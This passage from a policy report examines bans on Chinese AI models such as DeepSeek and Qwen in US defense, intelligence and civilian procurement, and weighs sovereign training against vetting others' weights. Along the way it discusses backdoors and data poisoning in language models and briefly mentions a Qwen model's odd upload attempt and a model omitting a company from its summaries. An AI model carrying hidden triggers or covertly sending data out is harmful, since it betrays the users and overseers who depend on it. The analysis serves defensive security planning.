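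Section 6604 is more explicit than section 1532 about outside operators, but it names an application instead of AI. It clearly covers DeepSeek's phone app and online service. An agency that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them with its own software could argue that it was using neither. The act addresses hosted models in section 6603, which, according to the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), applies intelligence agencies' AI policies to "publicly available models hosted in classified environments".

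The gap makes no difference for the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Unlike the CIA, they belong to the Defense Department, so section 1532 bans DeepSeek's weights there anyway.

### Order 2026-01 for civilian agencies

The government can also ban a supplier without a new statute. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council that studies risky suppliers and recommends orders against them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Department of Homeland Security can issue the recommended orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first order, in 2025, concerned the software company Acronis.

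DHS's order against DeepSeek, number 2026-01, is dated July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20, 88 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and must immediately remove their products or seek an exception. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to apply for an exception. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, before the public knew of the order. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also notes the delay in disclosing the order.

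The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so civilian agencies must remove even an American model fine-tuned from DeepSeek. Section 1532 leaves that question open for defense. Read literally, the phrase could also cover ordinary software whose programmers used a DeepSeek coding assistant. DHS probably did not intend that, since agencies could hardly find out how every supplier wrote its code. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reports that even third-party products built on DeepSeek will be hard to track.

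The order exempts national security systems and systems for the most closely held intelligence, so it does not apply to the classified systems that matter most to a military program. It also does not restrict private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A defense contractor that also sells to civilian agencies has to follow both sets of rules, and removal orders can bind contractors and subcontractors, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

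| | Qwen weights run offline | US model fine-tuned from DeepSeek | Subcontractor's DeepSeek coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (defense) | Allowed, unless the Secretary issues guidance | Probably illegal | Unclear |
| Section 6604 (intelligence) | Allowed | Probably allowed | Illegal on national security systems if it uses DeepSeek's own service |
| Order 2026-01 (civilian) | Allowed | Illegal | Illegal on agency systems, unclear on the subcontractor's own computers |

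Most of DHS's stated reasons concern data sent to China. Bot Mutiny quotes the order on DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese laws that give the state wide access to company infrastructure, and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these applies to weights on an isolated network. The order's warning that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" does apply, but DHS offers no example of a planted behavior. The order encourages agencies to monitor network traffic until they have removed DeepSeek, which could reveal a leak but would not show that a model was leaving a company out of its summaries.

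China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

A separate statute gives the Defense Department a power better suited to backdoors than any of these bans. The Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can exclude a supplier from national security systems because of supply chain risk, which Pentagon rules define as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The official must obtain an intelligence risk assessment, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The definition is not limited to Chinese companies, and the department's dispute with Anthropic involved an American one.

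### Bills and procurement rules in progress

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed bans that extend beyond DeepSeek or beyond defense. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a February 2025 House bill to remove DeepSeek from government devices. A Senate version, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, uses the word "application", as section 6604 does, so it would have the same gap on downloaded weights.

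The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go much further. It would have the supply chain council publish a list of AI developed by companies from adversary countries, and agencies could use listed AI only under exceptions such as research and testing. Qwen would very likely be on that list. The act would thus impose the broad ban that some summaries already attribute to section 1532. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) would change the same council's powers and add new categories of supplier and order.

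Congress could also use either of two bills for fiscal 2027 to extend the ban to all Chinese developers, or simply to define "developed by". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on June 15, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on August 5.

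The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, has drafted the broadest rule. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from February, defines "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that contractors could use only these systems, and that the clause would exclude any component that a non-American entity makes, develops or controls. The clause does not clarify when a system counts as American, so a model that NVIDIA trained from Qwen weights might or might not qualify. A defense version would also exclude France's Mistral, whose models the US Army has used. In June, GSA published a proposed rule on protecting government data that language models process, according to Gordon Rees'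 *July 2026 Government Contracts Legal Update and Podcast* (2026).

### Bans in allied countries and in China

Most American allies that restricted DeepSeek did so in early 2025, soon after its chatbot became popular, mainly over concerns about data. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and web services the same month, and Taiwan barred government agencies from using them. To protect the general public, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

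In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, website and API, but exempted its open models if the user runs them locally with no contact with the company's servers. The exemption makes sense if the danger is data going to China, but it doesn't account for backdoors. Section 1532 has no such exemption, so it covers both risks.

All of these measures name the same company. South Korea's restriction did not cover Qwen, which Park and colleagues later chose for their model of American military doctrine.

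China controls foreign models mainly by regulating services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the state's content rules and, if the service can influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. Regulators can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. But the rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a military laboratory that downloads Llama and runs it internally, as the developers of ChatBIT did. Beijing has separately pushed state companies to replace foreign software, which would discourage the use of foreign models.

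### What the Kaspersky and Huawei bans cost

The DeepSeek bans follow two earlier ones. In September 2017, DHS ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky's antivirus software and start removing it after 90 days. DHS argued that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence, and it now makes a similar argument about DeepSeek. It did not claim to have found a backdoor in Kaspersky's software. The supply chain act of 2018 grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

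Removing Kaspersky software was fairly easy. A DHS official told Congress in November 2017 that only about 15% of agencies had found it, and an administrator can usually replace one antivirus program with another. But the DHS order didn't cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, so Congress banned products developed "in whole or in part" by Kaspersky. AI models derived from a banned model pose the equivalent problem.

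Removing Huawei's equipment was much slower and more expensive, because it was bolted to towers. In 2020, Congress gave small American telephone carriers $1.9 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The carriers' approved costs were almost $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the remaining $3 billion until December 2024.

The next table compares how long each statute allowed before its ban took effect.

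| Target | Statute signed | Ban takes effect | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky software | December 2017 | October 2018 | 10 months |
| Huawei and ZTE, government purchases | August 2018 | August 2019 | 1 year |
| Huawei and ZTE, contractors' own use | August 2018 | August 2020 | 2 years |
| Chips from three Chinese makers | December 2022 | December 2027 | 5 years |
| DeepSeek, defense use | December 2025 | January 2026 | 30 days |

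Writing the rules for a ban can take years. Regulators first proposed a rule for the ban on Chinese chips in February 2026, more than three years after the statute, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The proposal would let contractors rely on certifications that a product contains no banned chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Government to Block Shady Semiconductors in Defense Contracts*. Section 1532 has no similar provision for contractors.

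Replacing a base model is more like replacing antivirus software than a radio tower, since it means installing another file. Most of the work comes afterward, when the program has to repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Fine-tuning took the Army about a day for its last TRACLM model. Checking 2,000 summaries from the new model at five minutes each would take officers about 167 hours.

### Whether origin is a good test for backdoors

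The best argument for banning models by country of origin is that no inspection can show that a model has no backdoor, but checking who developed it is quick. A ban also excludes developers acting on a government's orders, who have the best access of any attacker.

An attacker who poisons web pages can reach both Chinese and American models, because their developers train on much of the same text. A model altered by an insider at an American company would also pass an origin test, as would an altered copy of Llama uploaded by a hobbyist. A defense program that replaces an open-weight Chinese model with a closed American one can no longer examine the weights itself.

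A model's country of origin is also easy to check only when suppliers know and disclose it. In the hypothetical chain of models from Heron to Meridian-Mini, the contractor saw only the description "US-hosted language model". If DeepSeek had published Heron, the contractor would have broken the law without knowing it.

A rough calculation shows how much a ban depends on disclosure. Suppose a program could choose from 10,000 derived models, of which 7,000 have a Chinese base, in line with Lambert and Brand's share. Nobody knows the real backdoor rates, but suppose 1 in 100 models with a Chinese base has a backdoor, against 1 in 1,000 of the others. There would be 73 backdoored models, 70 with a Chinese base and three without.

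| Ban | Backdoored models it removes | Backdoored models left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only, all origins known | 1 | 72 |
| All Chinese bases, but 60% of models name no parent | 28 | 45 |
| All Chinese bases, all origins known | 70 | 3 |

The first row assumes that DeepSeek is the base of 100 of the 10,000 models, about the most that Lambert and Brand's figures allow. The 60% in the second row is the share of undocumented models that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. On these assumptions, extending the ban to all Chinese developers removes 27 more backdoored models, and making suppliers name the base model removes another 42. The full ban also removes 6,930 clean models. If Chinese bases had the same backdoor rate as the others, 1 in 1,000, the full ban would remove seven backdoored models and 6,993 clean ones.

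## Building base models for defense or vetting those of others

Even when a ban excludes base models of certain origins, a military program still needs a base model. It can train one from scratch under state control, start from an open-data model, license a closed model from a domestic company, use an ally's model, or vet foreign open weights. Each option excludes some of the people who could plant a backdoor, but not others.

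| Option | Example | Who loses the chance to plant a backdoor | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Switzerland's Apertus | Every outside developer | Insiders, anyone who poisons web text |
| Open-data model | Ai2's Olmo 3 | Nobody for certain, but anyone can search the data | The developer, insiders, web poisoners |
| Domestic closed model | OpenAI's models on US classified networks | Foreign developers and re-uploaders | Company insiders, web poisoners |
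| Ally's model | France's Mistral in US Army tools | Hostile governments acting through the developer | The ally, insiders, web poisoners |
| Vetted foreign weights | South Korean defense research on Qwen | Re-uploaders and careless attackers | The developer and its government |

### How far behind each option is

The leading closed models set the standard for performance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail them. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score.

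On December 3, 2026, the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which put it 177 days behind. These gaps grow daily until the next release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

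Other measurements give similar answers. The UK AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months and converts the lag into the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, then

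ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

so a closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The same formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 for Kimi and 2.1 for Ergo. Mozilla found that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours. An officer summarizes a field report in minutes, so a six-month gap should matter little there. It matters more for a coding agent that works through a whole software project.

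Open-data models are probably further behind than Ergo. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and Apertus has up to 70 billion. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Size is only a rough guide to ability. But even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a drone or a medic's laptop, so a program that needs a small model gets little benefit from the best open-weight scores.

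### What it costs to train from scratch

The computing cost of a training run is the number of processors times the hours they run times the hourly price per processor. The table uses $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it reported the cost of its V3 model. The figure for Apertus uses its developers' estimate of 90 days on 4,096 processors.

| Model | Weights | Processor-hours in the main run | Cost at $2 an hour |
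|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 8.8 million | $18 million |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $62 million |

The processors differ, so the hours are not strictly comparable. The cost also excludes staff, data, failed runs and earlier experiments, and a classified data center would cost more than a rented one. Still, a defense ministry could pay these sums. The Swiss run cost about as much as a few tanks, although it used about 85,000 times as many processor-hours as the US Army's last TRACLM fine-tuning run.

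The harder part is keeping up. All three models are at least a year old. At Mozilla's doubling time, a closed model released a year from now would handle tasks 4.5 times as long as one released today, so if a ministry trained only one model, it would soon be obsolete. The ministry would need a permanent team and a new training run about every year, and each run would probably cost more than the last.

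Image models are much cheaper to train than large language models. OpenAI reported that its largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is under $150,000. Many backbones small enough for a drone cost less. A defense program that cannot afford to match the best language models can therefore still train its own vision backbone.

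### Sovereign models in Europe and Asia

Switzerland has the clearest example of a sovereign model, Apertus. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Its developers built it for research and public services, not for the armed forces.

France has gone further in defense but has less control over training. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the forces and several attached agencies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral had already agreed in 2025 to develop defense models with the German company Helsing. Mistral is a private company that raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch firm ASML. The French state hosts the models but does not train them, so the arrangement is closer to licensing a domestic model than to building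 a sovereign one.

South Korea tried to require that its national models be developed independently. In August 2025, its government chose five teams to build them and supplied some of the teams with processors. In January 2026, it dropped the internet company Naver, whose model reused the weights of an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen without training them further. Any backdoor in that encoder would have carried over into Naver's model, which could have undone the benefit of training the rest domestically. Another team, Upstage, was accused of copying a model from the Chinese company Zhipu and responded by showing its training records. Few buyers of a downloaded model could demand such records from its developer.

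Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen as its foundation, according to Fedasiuk's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). In South Korea, Park and colleagues used Qwen for their model of American military doctrine. Neither model is sovereign under a strict definition, because the Chinese company Alibaba trained the weights they started from.

Allies may want their own models to avoid losing access to American ones, as well as to avoid backdoors. In 2026, the Trump administration briefly cut off foreigners from Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A European ministry that relied on Mythos would have lost access without having done anything wrong.

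### Whether in-house training solves the problem

Training from scratch removes the threat of a hostile developer, the attacker whose backdoors are most likely to survive fine-tuning. This is a large gain, but the model can still contain backdoors.

The first remaining problem is that a state developer would have to take nearly all of its training text from the web. The Army publications behind TRACLM would make up only 0.0005% of a training set as large as Apertus's 15 trillion tokens. The developer can filter web text but cannot read all of it, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. A backdoor planted this way is less likely to last than one planted by a hostile developer.

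The second is insiders. Suppose 200 people can change the data, the code or the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working for an enemy. The chance that at least one does is about 2%. If a second person must approve every change, the enemy needs two agents, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. The real chance would be higher, because a spy service that has recruited one employee will try to recruit another. A state that runs the training can at least impose such a rule, which it cannot do at Alibaba.

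A program may also use training data generated by other models, as the Army did for TRACLM. Ordinary backdoors rarely spread through such data, so it is probably less dangerous than a borrowed encoder.

In-house models also have fewer users. Cohere noticed Qwen3.8's odd upload attempt because it was testing the model, which is popular and public. Outsiders wouldn't test a classified model with a few hundred users, so its owner would have to do all the testing.

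Training a base model in-house works best for vision, because a program can also avoid web data. Taking one frame per second from Ukraine's 2 million hours of combat footage would give 7.2 billion images. Methods like the one behind DINOv2 can learn from these without labels, though the final detector would still need some labeled frames. An enemy could poison this training set only by getting into the archive or by painting patterns on its own vehicles, and the painted vehicles would do the model little harm without false labels.

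### What open data adds

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four model families that come with their training data and code: Pythia, Ai2's models, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data for Nemotron. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked included the information about data that the usual definition of open source requires.

An open-data model is free to download, and its main advantage is that users can search its training data for a known trigger. If an intelligence officer found the phrase "late orchard inventory" in a captured file, the army could search the whole training set and see the documents that contain it. If the developer had released only the weights, the army could test the phrase only on the finished model. Researchers outside the army can search the data too.

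A dishonest developer could publish clean data and train on something else. Repeating the whole run would expose this, but would take as much compute as the original training. If the developer publishes copies of the weights saved during training, as Ai2 does, a tester can use less compute by starting from one copy, training on the published data up to the next, and comparing the results. If the run has 100 such stretches and the developer cheated in only one, checking five of them takes about 5% of the run's compute but has only a 5% chance of including that stretch. Small differences between computers also make the comparison inexact, which would help hide a subtle change.

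### Losing access to a model

A program can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's quality or safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Defense Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports.

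The order was hard to carry out. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes two nearly identical department memos with different deadlines, September 2 in the first and September 29 in the second. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until August 1 to report every use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know which of its tools depend on Claude. A hidden Chinese base model creates the same tracing problem, although Anthropic never tried to hide its name.

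Within a month of the Air Force's letter, contractors learned that they could disregard it for now, ChinaTechNews reports. Senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos, and the agency had kept using it. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the two designations of Anthropic unlawful, writing of the government's justification that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A Pentagon official replied on September 3 that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by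 two votes to one, holding that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk.

OpenAI announced an agreement for the military's classified networks on the same day as the February order. MeriTalk reports that this agreement, too, has terms on domestic mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI's models would run only on cloud networks. A program therefore could not run one of these models on board a drone that must operate under jamming, even if the drone had room for it.

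Downloaded weights cannot be withdrawn, so in this respect foreign open weights are more dependable than a domestic closed model, but later versions may not be available. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, exempt technology already public through open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. An army that runs Qwen today could therefore keep it, but Beijing might delay or stop a later version.

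Developers can also tighten their license terms. In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that new licenses require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements.

A program can reduce its dependence on any model supplier by keeping a second model ready and holding its own test questions and fine-tuning data. It could then switch suppliers in the time it takes to repeat the fine-tuning and tests. A program that fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's service cannot take the resulting weights with it, but it can reuse the data.

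### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

The defense act that bans DeepSeek also requires the US Defense Department to examine the models it uses.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service. It was due within 180 days, and a report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

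*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) orders a framework for contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and applies to a model's weights and the data used to develop it. The department must then write the requirements into its procurement rules. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan to the cybersecurity certification that defense contractors already need. The section requires a progress update in June 2026 but sets no date for finishing the framework.

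The duty in Section 1513 applies to companies that contract with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. OpenAI would have to guard against its own insiders. An American company that hosts Qwen for the department would have to protect its copy of the weights, but Alibaba would have no duty because it has no such contract. The section can therefore improve security at a domestic developer, but it protects foreign weights only after they are downloaded, when a planted backdoor would already be inside.

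Section 1533 mandates a common method for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, documentation and security requirements. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and pure research systems are exempt. A targeting tool with 40 trained operators could therefore fall outside the assessment requirement, even though a backdoor in it could do more harm than one in a chatbot with a million users.

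The department's leadership also wants to move quickly. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes its AI strategy, which says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus expects the assessments may be less cautious than the law suggests. According to ChinaTechNews, an official told reporters that the department began using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days is enough to run a scanner and a standard set of questions, but hardly enough to test a model on each task staff will use it for.

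The assessment method would be most useful against backdoors if it required suppliers to name the base model and any model that wrote its training data. It would also require the department to record the hash of every file, scan the weights before fine-tuning, and repeat its tests whenever the weights changed. The scan and the tests could still miss a backdoor, but the records would show which systems to fix if someone found one later.

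### Standards or a ban

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues for standards rather than a general ban. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of models adapted by developers with no link to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk wants the government to require records of origin and automatic scans at the sites that distribute models, have NIST offer a certificate for weights, and make providers disclose where they process data. These measures are meant to deter casual attackers and establish who is responsible when a skilled one succeeds. Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a medium-sized model is free of backdoors.

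Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that NIST write standards that any model could pass, American or foreign. Contracts could then make them binding, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government data. The article predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. It also says testers can measure whether a model has backdoors. Testers can measure hijacking and jailbreaks, but without the trigger they can measure a backdoor's success rate only by luck. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access depend on tests for all AI models. The Atlantic Council recommends that the United States develop shared standards with Europe, which would make it easier to use an ally's model.

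Linux is a precedent for vetting what others built. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run operating systems derived from it. But programmers can read Linux's source code and trace a suspicious line to the person who added it. Nobody can do that with model weights, so the comparison fits models with open training data better than it fits Qwen, whose training data isn't public.

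The House committees want a stricter rule. Their report warns that a model can pass into other products under a new name, and that replacing it can take months. It also finds that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is a strong argument against relying on vetting. According to Smalley, the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work, evaluating them systematically, and starting an American open-weight initiative. The committees argue that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price the market demands. Amazon's release of Ergo 11 days later weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because Ergo is still nearly three months behind Kimi.

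Booz Allen argues that the government should block Chinese models by default. It says acting now would be far cheaper than removing the models later, and that China already keeps American models out of its government. It also proposes that any model "that cannot be proven trustworthy" should stay out of national security systems. Taken literally, this standard would exclude every model in the comparison, including Claude, because no test can prove that a model has no backdoor.

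The two sides are closer on defense than their titles suggest. Fedasiuk also wants a tougher rule for federal contractors, but only for models that process data on servers an adversary can reach. That rule would still allow Qwen on an isolated network, even though its developer could have planted a backdoor, while the committees' rule would exclude it. Fedasiuk's best objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on free downloads, but this applies much less to defense contractors, who can lose their contracts, than to the whole economy.

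A ban limited to defense work therefore seems reasonable for systems where a hidden behavior could get people killed. The resulting performance lag would be modest, about three months by Raschka's measure. American models would still need vetting, because insiders and poisoned web pages can affect them too.

On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, pointing to their lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Trump administration was considering a milder step than a ban, a requirement that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Disclosure would still help defense buyers, since many of them cannot tell which base model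 a product contains.

### Matching options to uses

Targeting needs a small model that runs on or near the weapon, and an error may be irreversible. Vision backbones are cheap enough to train that a program can build its own on its own footage. If it has to start from a public backbone, it should retrain every layer, which defeats most older backdoors but not the newest kind. Dependence on a contractor also matters. The US Army analyzes imagery with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to it. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that such deals discourage the military from learning to do this work and understand its risks.

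Summarizing intelligence requires a good language model on a classified network. Training one is too expensive for most states, so the realistic choices are a domestic closed model in a classified cloud or a domestic or allied open-weight model on isolated computers. An open-data model, even a somewhat weaker one, could serve as the unrelated second model that checks the first.

Coding benefits most from the strongest models, and reviewers can test the result before anyone uses it. Analyzing cyberattacks is an exception. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during a security test, leading closed models refused to process the malicious commands. Hugging Face's staff instead analyzed the attack with Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on their own hardware, Uren reports. A military security team might face the same refusals, so it could keep an open-weight model on an isolated machine for such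 work, preferably an American model trained to refuse less.

Logistics tasks are usually short, and ordinary software can check many of the results. For example, it can compare a model's count of the tires in a depot with a database. Older or weaker models are often good enough for these tasks.

| Use | Train from scratch | Open-data model | Domestic closed model | Ally's open weights | Vetted foreign weights |
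|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Best choice, on the program's own images | Good starting point if the program retrains every layer | Unsuitable for a drone without a link | Usable, with every layer retrained | Avoid |
| Intelligence summaries | Too expensive for most states | Good as the second model | Good in a classified cloud | Good on an isolated network | Research only |
| Coding | Too far behind | Short tasks only | Best choice, with code review | Good backup | Avoid |
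| Logistics | Not worth the cost | Good, including offline | Good where there is a link | Good, including offline | Possible where the law allows it and software checks the output |
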